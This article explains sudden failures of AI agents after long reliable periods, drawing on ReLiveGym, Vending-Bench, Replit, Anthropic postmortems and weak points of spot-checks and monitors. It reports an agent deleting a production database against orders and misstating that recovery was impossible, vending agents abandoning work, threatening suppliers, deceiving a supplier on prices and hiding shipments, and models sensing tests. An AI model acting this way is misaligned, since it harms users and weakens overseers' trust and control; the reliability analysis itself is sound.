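# Detecting rare sudden failures after long stretches of reliable AI behaviour

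## What a sudden failure after reliable operation is

Some AI systems do a job correctly for days or weeks and then abruptly stop doing it. For example, in *ReLiveGym*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) instructed Claude Haiku, a language model, to deliver one digest a day for 30 simulated days, each covering ten popular Reddit posts from the day before. The system worked normally for the first week, then was inactive for three weeks. On the last day it resumed and tried to deliver all the missed digests at once.

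A reviewer who read all seven digests from that first week and checked every post in them would have found nothing wrong, because nothing was wrong. Seven good days usually make an eighth likely, but these digests would have looked the same if the system had been about to work for the whole month. Reading them more closely would not have helped the reviewer tell whether the second week would go well.

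### Agents, harnesses and runs

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. An *agent* is a language model together with the software that runs it, the *harness*, which lets the model act over many steps through tools such as a web browser or a file system. The harness also supplies the model's instructions, keeps its memory and determines how and when it starts work. Jin and colleagues likewise define an agent as a harness plus a model, and the digest case shows why the harness belongs in the definition. The system could stay inactive for too long only because its harness included a tool for setting its own waiting time. A fixed daily schedule would have started the same model the next morning.

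A *run* is one continuous attempt by an agent at a task, or one continuous period of operation. The digest job was a single run of 30 days, while a coding agent may finish a run in ten minutes. A *failure-free record* is a stretch of tests or operation in which nobody observed a failure, though one may have happened unnoticed.

### Isolated, persistent and triggered failures

Engineers settled much of the general vocabulary for failures long before language models existed. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as a transition from correct to incorrect service. A failure in this sense is an event that happens at a particular time. Its cause and the duration of the incorrect service are separate from the event itself, but both matter to anyone trying to detect the failure.

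An *isolated failure* is a single wrong output or act, with correct behaviour before and after it. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents eight weeks of failures in a personal-assistant agent with about 40 scheduled jobs. One nightly job was meant to collect signals from the user's notes and look for connections between them. One night a logging bug put error messages where the notes should have been, and the model turned them into a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a site that hosts AI models). The user received the fabricated analysis as a routine digest. An isolated failure can also be serious. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

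A *persistent failure* is a lasting change to degraded behaviour that begins at a definite moment. The oversleeping digest agent had one, and so did Wu's assistant. A new component in the assistant looked for a registry file in three wrong places, then fell back to working without its filter for five days. The component logged the fallback, but nobody read the log entry.

A *triggered failure* is one that was possible all along but appears only when a particular condition first occurs. Wu's assistant once finished a task and saved some notes in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. The model treated this as an ordinary file name, but the harness gave it a special meaning. If the file held any text, the model was to answer with a bare acknowledgement code when nothing needed attention, and another part of the system deleted that code from outgoing messages. As a result, the user got no replies for 13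 hours. Every component worked as its designers intended, and the setup caused no trouble until the model happened to choose that name.

Avižienis and colleagues call a flaw of this kind a dormant fault, which becomes active when the right input arrives. "Triggered" therefore describes a failure's cause, while "isolated" and "persistent" describe its duration, so one failure can carry two labels. The HEARTBEAT.md failure was both triggered and persistent. The invented crisis was isolated, and it was triggered by a single malformed character in text the system had collected from the web. Wu's procedure for investigating incidents includes asking "why now and not before", a useful question about any failure that follows a long period of reliable operation.

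### The contrast with gradual drift

People who maintain machine-learning systems have worried for years about a slower kind of failure, in which a model's predictions get worse as the world changes after its training data was collected. *Gradual drift* is a decline spread over many small steps. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) defines *sudden drift* as a change in the data at a precise moment. *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) gives examples of both from fraud detection. Fraudsters may adapt their methods over months, so that the detector slowly becomes less accurate, or a policy change may bring a spike of new tactics overnight.

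Regular checks can warn a reviewer of a gradual decline, but not of a sudden failure. If a detector catches 95% of frauds in January, 93% in March and 90% in May, someone who checks every two months can see the decline, and missing one check does little harm. A sudden failure has no such decline before it, so the last check beforehand can look as good as the first.

A model can fail suddenly without a sudden change in the world. *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of four standard types of forecasting model on data without abrupt changes from hospitals, airlines, weather stations and the stock market. Some models declined gradually, while others held up for a long time and then deteriorated fast. One neural network forecast accurately for a year before it began to go wrong, while a simpler model on the same data stayed accurate. These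 were small models that predict numbers, so the result is a precedent for agents but hardly direct evidence about them. Still, it shows that monitoring incoming data for abrupt changes is not enough to anticipate every sudden failure.

A sudden failure can have a cause that builds up slowly. For example, a program that leaks a little memory every hour may work properly until the memory runs out. A failure counts as sudden here if the outputs stay correct up to a definite moment, however long the cause took to develop.

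### From onset to repair

Most of the remaining terms fit on a single timeline. Suppose the digest agent had worked for an owner who did not look at the digests until day 15, noticed the gap and put the agent on a fixed daily schedule the next day. (In the actual experiment nobody stepped in.)

| Day | What happens | Term |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | A correct digest arrives every day | Failure-free record |
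| 8 | The digest does not arrive | Onset |
| 8–14 | No digests, and no alarm | Silent failure |
| 15 | The owner looks and notices | Discovery, after a detection delay of seven days |
| 16 | The owner changes the schedule and digests resume | Repair |

The *onset* is the moment a persistent failure begins. Here it is easy to date, because a digest either arrives or does not. In other work it can be hard to date even afterwards. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) uses the pattern of an agent's tool calls to locate a "meltdown", when the agent starts looping and contradicting itself. By the paper's definition, though, the agent's work was already wrong while it still looked coherent, so the real onset comes before the visible breakdown.

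A *silent failure* produces no error signal, so automatic indicators stay normal. The term has other meanings. Avižienis and colleagues use it for a failure in which the system delivers nothing at all, and they would call a failure without a warning "unsignaled". *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) calls a failure silent when a run that did not solve its task still ends on a correct-looking step. The first, broader sense covers both the missing digests and the invented platform crisis, which reached its reader as several paragraphs of fluent text.

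*Detection delay* is the time, or the number of actions, between a failure's onset and its discovery. It often matters more than repair time. The silent failures in Wu's records lasted between 13 hours and 60 days, and noticing a failure typically took ten to a hundred times as long as fixing it. That ratio is a reason to work on detecting silent failures sooner, but it comes from one system with one owner. Wu also collected only failures that had been silent for a while, so the ratio does not apply to failures that are obvious when they happen.

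The *hazard rate* is the chance of failing in the next unit of time or work, given no failure so far. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, lists "force of mortality" as another name for it. For example, an 85-year-old has survived longer than a 30-year-old but is much more likely to die within the year. An agent's hazard rate may also rise during a run, or it may fall or stay constant. If it stays constant, an agent that reaches day 50 is as likely to fail that day as it was on day 1. The choice of unit also matters, because an agent that is idle for most of the day runs for many hours but takes few actions.

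*Prevalence* is the share of inspected items that contain an error, regardless of their order. Suppose two agents have each produced 100 digests, and ten of each agent's digests are bad. Prevalence is 10% for both. But if the first agent's bad digests are scattered throughout and the second's are the last ten, the first agent's owner can expect about one bad digest in the next ten, while the second's should expect ten. Rabanser and colleagues similarly criticise how researchers test agents, because average accuracy cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random equally often.

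### Spot-checks, periodic reviews and what they assume

People can read only some of what an agent produces. A *spot-check* is human inspection of a small sample of outputs. A *periodic review* is human inspection only at fixed intervals. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that automatic monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, and that people read about 50 of those. It estimates that people read a millionth of agent activity or less.

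*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents while they work, because agents err at rates and in patterns that a review of outputs does not detect. Wu's experience only partly conflicts with this. A person reading the output discovered about 70% of the silent failures, while thousands of automatic tests reported no problem. This comparison favours the human reader, because any failure the tests had caught would never have entered the collection. Some of the failures found by reading had also been running for days or weeks by then.

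Every conclusion from a spot-check or a periodic review depends on the assumption that the inspected part resembles the rest. Financial auditors, who have relied on samples for decades, state this assumption openly. Under *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American listed companies, auditors should choose items so that they can expect the sample to be representative. Every item should have a chance of selection, and ideally the selection should cover the entire period under audit. The 50 transcripts at Anthropic do not meet these conditions, because they come from flagged transcripts and a failure that raises no flag has no chance of selection. They probably serve another purpose.

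Isolated failures don't undermine the assumption. If one digest in a thousand is invented and the invented ones occur at random, a random sample of digests fairly represents the rest. The sample may well contain no invented digests, but a statistician can calculate how much a larger sample would improve the odds of finding one.

A persistent failure breaks the assumption because the outputs before and after its onset come from what are in effect two different systems. Everything a reviewer inspected before the onset came from the system that worked, so a bigger sample from the first week only describes that week more exactly. The auditors' remedy of sampling from the entire period is available to someone reviewing a finished year. The owner of a working agent wants to know how it will behave in the future, and cannot sample outputs that don't exist yet.

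In a triggered failure, the dangerous case differs from the inspected ones by a condition rather than a date. If the condition is that a file called HEARTBEAT.md has just been created, a reviewer could read ten thousand of an assistant's replies without seeing one produced under it.

If a reviewer had picked three of the digest agent's delivered digests at random on day 20, all three would have been good, because the failure consisted of missing digests. According to the PCAOB standard, an auditor cannot find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones and has to sample from a source that includes what is missing. For the digests, that source is the calendar. A reviewer who picked a date at random and asked for that day's digest would have had a better than even chance of discovering the failure on the first attempt.

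## How AI agents work well and then break down

The digest agent went quiet when it failed, but many agents keep working after something has gone wrong, and their logs show how a breakdown develops. Some of the most detailed logs come from *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which put language models in charge of a vending machine business for months of simulated time. Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents.

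### A delivery that had not arrived

Each agent started with $500 and paid $2 a day for the machine's location. It had to find suppliers on the web, order stock by email and set prices, while a second AI agent did the physical work, such as filling the machine. These tasks are easy individually, but it was difficult to keep doing them for 2,000 messages, which took five to ten hours of real time.

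Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average of $2,218 in cash and inventory at the end of its five runs. The one person who tried the task ended with $844. In its best run, the model tracked the sales of each product and worked out that weekends were busier, but in its worst it sold nothing. On average its sales stopped on day 102, about four fifths of the way through a run, and every other model's sales also stopped before the end.

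The breakdowns usually began the same way. When an agent ordered goods, the supplier's email gave an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, the agent treated the goods as delivered, although they might not arrive until later in the day, and told its helper to put them in the machine. The helper reported an error because the storeroom was empty. The agent then looked for a deeper cause and acted on whatever explanation it came up with, where a person would have waited or checked again in the afternoon.

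In the shortest Sonnet run, of about 18 simulated days, the agent searched for an emergency contact, wrote to an executive team that did not exist and declared the business closed. The $2 fee kept coming out of its account, so it reported the fee to the FBI as a financial crime. The harness kept sending a standard reminder to continue the mission, but the agent refused and at one point replied that the business was "physically non-existent".

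Other models failed differently after the same mistake. In its worst run, OpenAI's o3-mini began to write that it was using a tool without calling the tool in the required format, so nothing happened for about 1,300 messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, before the goods arrived, and then accused the supplier of keeping the money. It threatened legal action every day, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second.

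A language model chooses its next step based on the text in front of it, including its own earlier messages. After ten emails about a crisis, an eleventh is a likely next step. *Beyond pass@1* infers a similar tendency from thousands of shorter runs, in which agents that had made a wrong tool call or adopted a wrong hypothesis tended to stick with it. Recovery was possible but rare. An agent based on Gemini 2.0 Flash announced that its business had failed and did nothing useful for more than 800 messages. Then it reread an old email, noticed the date and worked out that it had tried to stock its goods before they arrived. It filled the machine and made some sales.

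Strange behaviour like this also occurred outside simulations. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It lost money, and Anthropic reported that it at one point claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

### Whether a full memory is to blame

Backlund and Petersson compared when the vending agents' memory filled up and when their sales stopped, and concluded that a growing input could not fully explain the failures. The agents saw only the latest 30,000 tokens of their own history (a token is a word or part of a word). They could no longer see anything older unless they had saved it with their note-taking tools. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's memory filled up on day 51 and its sales stopped on day 102. Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling on day 8, long before its memory was full. Across nine models, the correlation between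 the two dates was only 0.17.

The conclusion that full memories do not cause the breakdowns is reasonable, but the correlation between the day a model's memory filled and the day it stopped selling is weak support for it. One model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, stopped selling on day 25 and did not fill its memory until day 111. Among the other eight models, the correlation is about 0.8. This does not prove that full memories cause breakdowns, because an agent that gets through its days quickly will reach both dates later in the calendar, but it leaves the question open. Seven of the nine models stopped selling after their memories had filled, when old messages were already disappearing, so forgetting may have played a part.

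More memory did not help. GPT-4o mini did worse with a memory of 60,000 tokens than with one of 10,000. *Beyond pass@1* describes a related test, in which ten models could write notes that the harness then showed them at every step. On long tasks, the notes lowered the scores of six models and made little difference to the other four.

### How current models do

The 2025 scores are now out of date. In Andon Labs' successor test, *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs the business for a simulated year. Suppliers may cheat or go bankrupt, deliveries may be late and customers may demand refunds, but the agents also have better tools for notes and reminders. GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of about $15,500. The top models use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of the decline that ended the earlier runs.

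Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports averages of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites an estimate that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000. By that estimate, the agents are still far from running the business well, but the best of them no longer seem to break down while running it.

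This is real progress, though five or six runs per model are too few to reveal a breakdown that happens in one run in a hundred. Bad behaviour can also go unnoticed in the final balance. On day 200 of one run, Opus 5.5 took the prices it had paid its previous distributor, cut each by about a fifth and told a new supplier that the distributor had charged those amounts. Grok 4.7 recorded a policy of hiding duplicate shipments in its notes. Because an agent rereads its notes, it can keep repeating a bad decision recorded there while sales continue as usual.

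Some models also recognise that they are being tested. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth. The model recalled details of the simulation from the original Vending-Bench paper, and it took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and a customer's complaint for an exam question. It also placed small orders and missed out on wholesale prices. An agent that suspects a test may behave better or worse in a real business, so a steady simulated year is somewhat weaker evidence about a real one.

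### Agents that sleep between tasks

Many real agents, unlike a vending agent, have little to do until something happens. Jin and colleagues built ReLiveGym, the source of the digest example, to study such agents. Its eight tasks use real news, market prices, company filings and Reddit posts from 2026, which the simulator replays in their original order over several weeks. Some tasks are routine, such as the digest or a regular price check. Others need judgement, such as warning the user about news before it moves the odds on a betting market. The team tested eight fairly cheap models because a single run with a stronger model could use up a $20 budget.

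The experiment compared three ways of waking an agent:

- **Sleep:** the model chooses how long to wait, and the harness wakes it when the time is up.
- **Watcher:** the model writes a small program that keeps checking for some event and hands control back when the event occurs.
- **Schedule:** the harness starts a short session at set times, and the model can add, move or delete those times.

No approach was best on every task. On two website tasks, agents with the sleep tool sometimes skipped entire days, and scheduled agents did far better. On a forecasting task, scheduled agents did worse. They woke most often, and they kept moving their forecasts towards 0% or 100% until many were confidently wrong.

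A schedule ensures that the model starts, but the model may still not do the job. One scheduled digest agent decided to "wait until more comments are settled before notification" and missed its deliveries. Like the agent that slept for three weeks, it departed from clear instructions.

Other runs were bad from the beginning. In a task to pick Reddit posts likely to become popular, agents tended to choose a sleep interval at the start and keep it for weeks. One Qwen agent that woke every 12 hours scored 5.5 out of 100, while agents that used the same model but woke every six hours scored 38. Another agent woke on schedule and did nothing each time. An owner could catch failures like these in the first few days, but could not have caught the digest agent's failure that early.

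Jin and colleagues ran each combination of model and waking method three to six times. They then calculated how much of the variation in scores came from the model, the waking method, their interaction and chance differences between repeated runs. Among the five strongest models on each task, differences between repeated runs of the same combination were always the largest source of variation. Some of these differences came from luck in single decisions, which averages out over a longer test. The rest came from habits that affected a whole run, such as sleeping too long or forgetting the instructions, which a longer test does not average out. Someone who has watched an agent succeed for a month has therefore learned less about its next run than it may seem.

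One remedy was to start three copies of an agent, use only the output of the copy with the best record so far each day, and drop weaker copies on days 2 and 7. This raised scores on the Reddit task for both models tested and all three waking methods, but increased costs by about 60%. It did not consistently help with the news alerts. The method removes agents that start badly, but it can miss an agent that works for a week and then stops, because that agent would have had a perfect record at both cuts.

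### A deleted database

The Replit deletion mentioned earlier was more serious than the failures above, which did little or no harm. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with Replit's coding agent and posting about his progress. On the ninth day the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although Lemkin had told it to make no more changes without permission. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he was able to recover it.

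The nine days were productive, but Lemkin had already complained about invented data and changes he had not asked for. These problems were a reason to expect more trouble, but he could not have predicted from them when it would come or that it would be a deletion. A daily review would not have prevented the damage, because a single command did all of it. Lemkin could recover only because an older copy of the data still existed outside the agent's reach.

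### Measuring a meltdown

People found most of these breakdowns by reading logs. *Beyond pass@1* proposes a way to find them automatically, by measuring how varied an agent's recent tool calls are. The measure is *entropy*, which is zero when an agent keeps using one tool and rises as it spreads its calls over more tools. For the last five calls it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of those calls that went to tool $i$. Five calls to one tool give 0 bits, and five calls to five different tools give 2.32 bits. A meltdown begins, by this definition, when the entropy exceeds 1.711 bits and is also higher than it was five calls earlier.

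Five calls allow only a few possible entropy values, so the threshold is less precise than it looks. If an agent uses two tools twice each and a third tool once, the entropy is 1.52 bits, which is below the threshold. If it uses one tool twice and three others once each, the entropy is 1.92 bits, which is above it. In practice, an agent counts as melting down when it uses at least four different tools in five calls after a stretch of less varied calls.

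The experiment covered ten models with public weights. On tasks that would take a person at least two hours, the rule flagged 19% of runs by DeepSeek V3 and 13% of runs by MiniMax M2.5, typically around steps 17 and 24 respectively. The rate was 4% or lower for the other eight models. The two models flagged most often also had the highest partial-credit scores on these tasks. The paper calls this a paradox and suggests that capable models try ambitious plans, some of which break down.

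A simpler explanation is that capable agents probably use several different tools in a row more often than weak ones do. An agent that lists a folder, reads a file, runs a command and writes a result has used four tools, and it may be working well. An agent that calls one tool over and over has an entropy of zero, so the rule cannot detect the looping that the paper counts as a sign of meltdown. (The harness did stop runs that repeated an identical call three times within six steps.) Haiku's daily threats to its supplier would have scored low on this measure, and o3-mini's 1,300 messages contained no valid tool calls to measure. The percentages are therefore a poor estimate of how often agents break down. A change in the variety of tool calls is not enough on its own to detect a breakdown, though better automatic detectors may exist.

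### A formula for a sudden flip

Each failure described so far had a trigger, such as an early-morning check or a badly chosen sleeping time. The physicists Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo argue that a model can also flip from good to bad output without any new information, mistake or randomness. In *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025), they first derived a formula for when the flip happens.

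The formula describes an *attention head*, a part of a language model that sets how much weight each earlier piece of text gets when the model predicts the next one. The model represents each piece of text as a vector, a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow. The *dot product* of two vectors, written $A \cdot B$, is large when the arrows are long and point in similar directions.

Let $A$ be the prompt, $B$ a good output and $D$ a bad one, and suppose the model has produced $n$ good outputs so far. The head compares the latest item, a $B$, with everything in the text. It gives each item a weight proportional to the exponential of its dot product with $B$, so the prompt gets $e^{A \cdot B}$ and each good output gets $e^{B \cdot B}$. The weighted average of all the items is

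$$c = \frac{e^{A \cdot B}\,A + n\,e^{B \cdot B}\,B}{e^{A \cdot B} + n\,e^{B \cdot B}}.$$

The next output is $B$ or $D$, whichever has the larger dot product with $c$. The bad output wins once $c \cdot D$ is greater than $c \cdot B$. The denominator of $c$ is the same on both sides and cancels, which leaves

$$n\,e^{B \cdot B}\; B \cdot (D - B) \;>\; e^{A \cdot B}\; A \cdot (B - D).$$

Solving for $n$ gives the number of good outputs before the flip:

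$$n^* \approx e^{A \cdot B - B \cdot B} \times \frac{A \cdot (B - D)}{B \cdot (D - B)},$$

rounded up to a whole number. A delayed flip needs two conditions. The prompt must favour the good output ($A \cdot B > A \cdot D$), or the model would go wrong at once. Good outputs must also favour the bad one ($B \cdot D > B \cdot B$), or it would never go wrong. Readers of the 2025 paper should note that it writes $G$ for good and $B$ for bad, so its $B$ is the opposite of the one here.

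For example, let $B \cdot B = 1$, $A \cdot B = 3$, $A \cdot D = 2$ and $B \cdot D = 1.1$. Then $n^* \approx e^2 \times 1 / 0.1 \approx 73.9$, so the model produces 74 good outputs and then a bad one.

| Good outputs so far | Prompt's share of attention | Lead of good over bad | Next output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.000 | Good |
| 10 | 42% | 0.367 | Good |
| 40 | 16% | 0.072 | Good |
| 73 | 9.2% | 0.001 | Good |
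| 74 | 9.1% | −0.0001 | Bad |

Each good output takes a little attention away from the prompt, which kept the outputs good. The lead shrinks steadily from the first step, but a reader sees no sign of this because the 74 outputs before the flip are equally good. Small changes can also greatly change when the flip happens. If $A \cdot B$ were 4 instead of 3, the model would produce 402 good outputs first, and if $B \cdot D$ were 1 or less, it would never flip.

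Real models have many attention heads in many layers, so the formula needs testing on them. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, tried it on six small models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, with 124 million to 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They measured the vectors inside each model and compared the formula's predictions with the model's output. The formula was right in 16 of 18 cases, but a rule that always predicts an immediate flip would have been right in 13, so at most five cases could test how well the formula predicts failures after a good start.

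*Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (Huo and Johnson, 2026) extended the theory to many layers and added a model with 12 billion parameters. Its rule correctly separated immediate flips from delayed ones in 19 of 21 cases. This is encouraging, but making that distinction is much easier than predicting a number like 74.

The tests also differ greatly from the work agents do. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the models continued short prompts without tools. Johnson and Huo acknowledge that safety training may remove the second condition for many topics, but they expect that new topics or hostile prompts could restore it. An agent also keeps receiving new text, such as emails and error messages, and in the theory any such text can make the flip happen earlier or later. The formula shows that a fixed rule with no randomness can produce a long run of good outputs and then a lasting failure,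 but it does not explain the breakdowns in the vending business, most of which began with a false belief about a delivery.

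## Sudden degradation from the software around a model

The failures in the vending business developed during a run, as an agent reacted to its own earlier messages. An agent can also get worse because somebody changed the software around its model. The model stays the same, but each request and response passes through other programs. One program picks a server, another chooses words from the probabilities the model calculates, and the harness adds instructions and removes old messages. The agent's owner rarely sees these programs and may not hear about changes to them.

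### Three overlapping faults in August 2025

In early August 2025, some users began complaining that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traces the complaints to three separate faults in how the company ran its models.

The earliest was a routing error. Anthropic was preparing servers that would let Claude Sonnet 4 take in a million tokens at once, and from 5 August some shorter requests went to those servers by mistake. The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, which unintentionally sent many more short requests to the wrong place. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

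Meanwhile, on 25 August, Anthropic had misconfigured its servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips. Claude then occasionally produced text that made no sense in context, such as a Thai greeting in an English answer or an obvious syntax error in code. The problem lasted until 28 August for two Opus models and 2 September for Sonnet 4.

An earlier repair had hidden the remaining fault for eight months. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and separate code then picks one. To save time, Anthropic's code used a shortcut called *approximate top-k*, which quickly finds the most probable tokens. The trouble developed in four steps:

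1. In December 2024 engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared from consideration on TPUs. They added a workaround.
2. They later found a cause. The compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, ran some calculations at higher precision than others, so different parts of the program disagreed about which token was the most probable.
3. On 26 August 2025 they released new code that fixed the disagreement, and removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer necessary.
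4. The workaround had also been masking a deeper fault in the shortcut itself. For certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip handles together), the shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong tokens.

The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and switching on a debugging tool could change the result. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and undid the change in that model on 4 September. It also undid the change in Opus 3 after users reported matching problems, and in Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it could not reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4.

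In this case, a repair activated a dormant fault. The eight months without trouble were good evidence about the code with the workaround in place, but little evidence about how the code would behave without the workaround.

### Why a few users had most of the trouble

Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that if one message in a conversation went to the wrong server, the next ones probably did too. Suppose 1,000 people each send 50 messages, and 0.8% of all messages, or 400, go to the wrong server. If the errors were spread at random, about 330 people would get at least one bad reply, usually only one. If routing were perfectly sticky, eight people would get 50 bad replies each and the other 992 would get none.

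About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server, and some were affected much more than others. Users who complained and users who saw no problem could therefore both be right. For someone running a long task, a fault in 0.8% of requests could in effect be persistent.

### Why the usual checks missed the faults

Anthropic's usual checks did not catch the faults in time. The company normally tests changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Its engineers also make spot checks and try new versions on a small "canary" group of users first.

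Benchmarks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and may still give the right answer. A small fault can also be hidden by sampling error. An 80% score on a 500-question benchmark has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. Misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower that score by only about 0.6 points, even if every misrouted request produced a wrong answer. A benchmark run on a separate test system would not have shown the routing error, and Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems its customers use.

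Spot checks have a similar weakness, because an engineer who tries 20 prompts will usually miss a fault that affects 0.8% of requests. Anthropic does not separately explain why the canary releases failed to catch the problems. One likely reason is that a canary release tests one change at a time, while the traffic change of 29 August did harm only because the routing error already existed. The fault in the shortcut also depended on batch size, and a small group of users may not produce the same batches as the full traffic.

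Anthropic's privacy rules also limited its engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The company knew that complaints were increasing, but it did not immediately connect the spike on 29 August to that day's traffic change. It opened an investigation in late August, about three weeks after the routing error began.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

A similar degradation happened the following spring, this time in the harness. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, again found three overlapping causes. Customers who used the models directly, without Anthropic's agent software, were unaffected.

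| Change to Claude Code | Period | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March – 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | 26 March – 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to write less | 16–20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered the reasoning effort deliberately, because Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen, and internal tests suggested that less thinking would reduce quality only slightly. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the decision.

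The deletion of earlier reasoning was a bug, and a clear example of a failure that is both triggered and persistent. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made its earlier edits. Anthropic wanted to clear old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour away, to make the session cheaper to resume. Instead, the program cleared it again at every later turn. A session could go well all morning, but after the user took a long lunch, the agent would keep working while repeatedly losing its earlier reasoning. Users described it as forgetful and repetitive.

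The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and the staff's own use of the product. Most tests do not include an hour's pause. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to find. One ran only inside the company. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

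The instruction to write less limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and usually 100 in a final answer. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed lines of the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. Broader tests before release might have caught this problem, but not necessarily the deletion bug, which needed a particular sequence of events.

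### User complaints as a way to detect failures

In both cases, Anthropic says users' reports helped it find the causes. AI services often rely on people to report problems. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. People, such as customers and engineers, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Automatic monitors also raised more false alarms for the AI services (11.0%, compared with 3.8%).

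Part of the difference may come from immature monitoring, since almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview. But some AI failures are hard for ordinary monitors to detect at any stage of development. In 14.5% of the severe AI incidents that Chen and colleagues studied closely, the service ran without errors but returned a bad answer. A monitor that counts failed requests or measures response times can't detect these failures.

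User complaints can be misleading evidence of degradation, however. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that the August 2025 failures were notable because complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded. Users can think an unchanged model has got worse because their expectations have changed, their projects have become harder, or randomness in its word choice has produced several poor answers in a row.

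In October 2025, OpenAI investigated a wave of complaints about its coding agent, Codex. Its own use of the product and its main business figures had shown no clear problem. Engineers improved the feedback command so that they could trace a complaint to the exact hardware involved, and were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) found no single large cause but several small ones, including slightly worse results on some older hardware and a bug that made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer. That bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

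The investigation also missed a fault that slowed some of the programs the agent launched. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the developer John Zachary Fitch, traces the fault to a security measure that deleted some settings before the rest of Codex started. Without those settings, programs on some users' computers could not find certain fast software libraries and used slow ones without warning. One calculation took 2.7 seconds instead of 0.24. The first affected version came out on 1 October 2025, and OpenAI corrected the fault in January 2026, a day after Fitch reported the cause. This is Fitch's own account, although OpenAI's release notes thank Fitch for the investigation. The fault lasted about 100 days and went undetected through a month of intense complaints and the dedicated search that followed.

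Users also have to notice a failure before they can complain about it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes a user who pointed out that people working directly with the agent can correct a bad answer, while in an automated pipeline the error may stay hidden until several tasks later. Many agents that run for days work in such pipelines.

### Errors that become plausible text

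Wu's personal assistant shows how a fault in ordinary software can reach a person as a convincing report. Wu calls output *fail-plausible* when the system turns an internal error into fluent, believable and false content. The invented "Hugging Face platform crisis" began when a malformed character interrupted a program that was writing a request to a language model. The server received half a request and returned the error message "Bad JSON". A logging function printed the message to the channel that the next program read for results, so it was stored as a finding and then passed to the model that wrote the analysis.

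A three-character change stopped the failure by sending the log messages to a separate channel. A better model might have recognised the error messages, but Wu's main remedy was to keep them out of the model's input.

On another occasion, a monitoring program's alert ended up in the assistant's chat history. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied with instructions for changing a security setting on the computer. Software can also produce fail-plausible output without a model. When a weekly review job could not reach its model, a simple backup program sent out leftover headings as the review and recorded that the model had worked.

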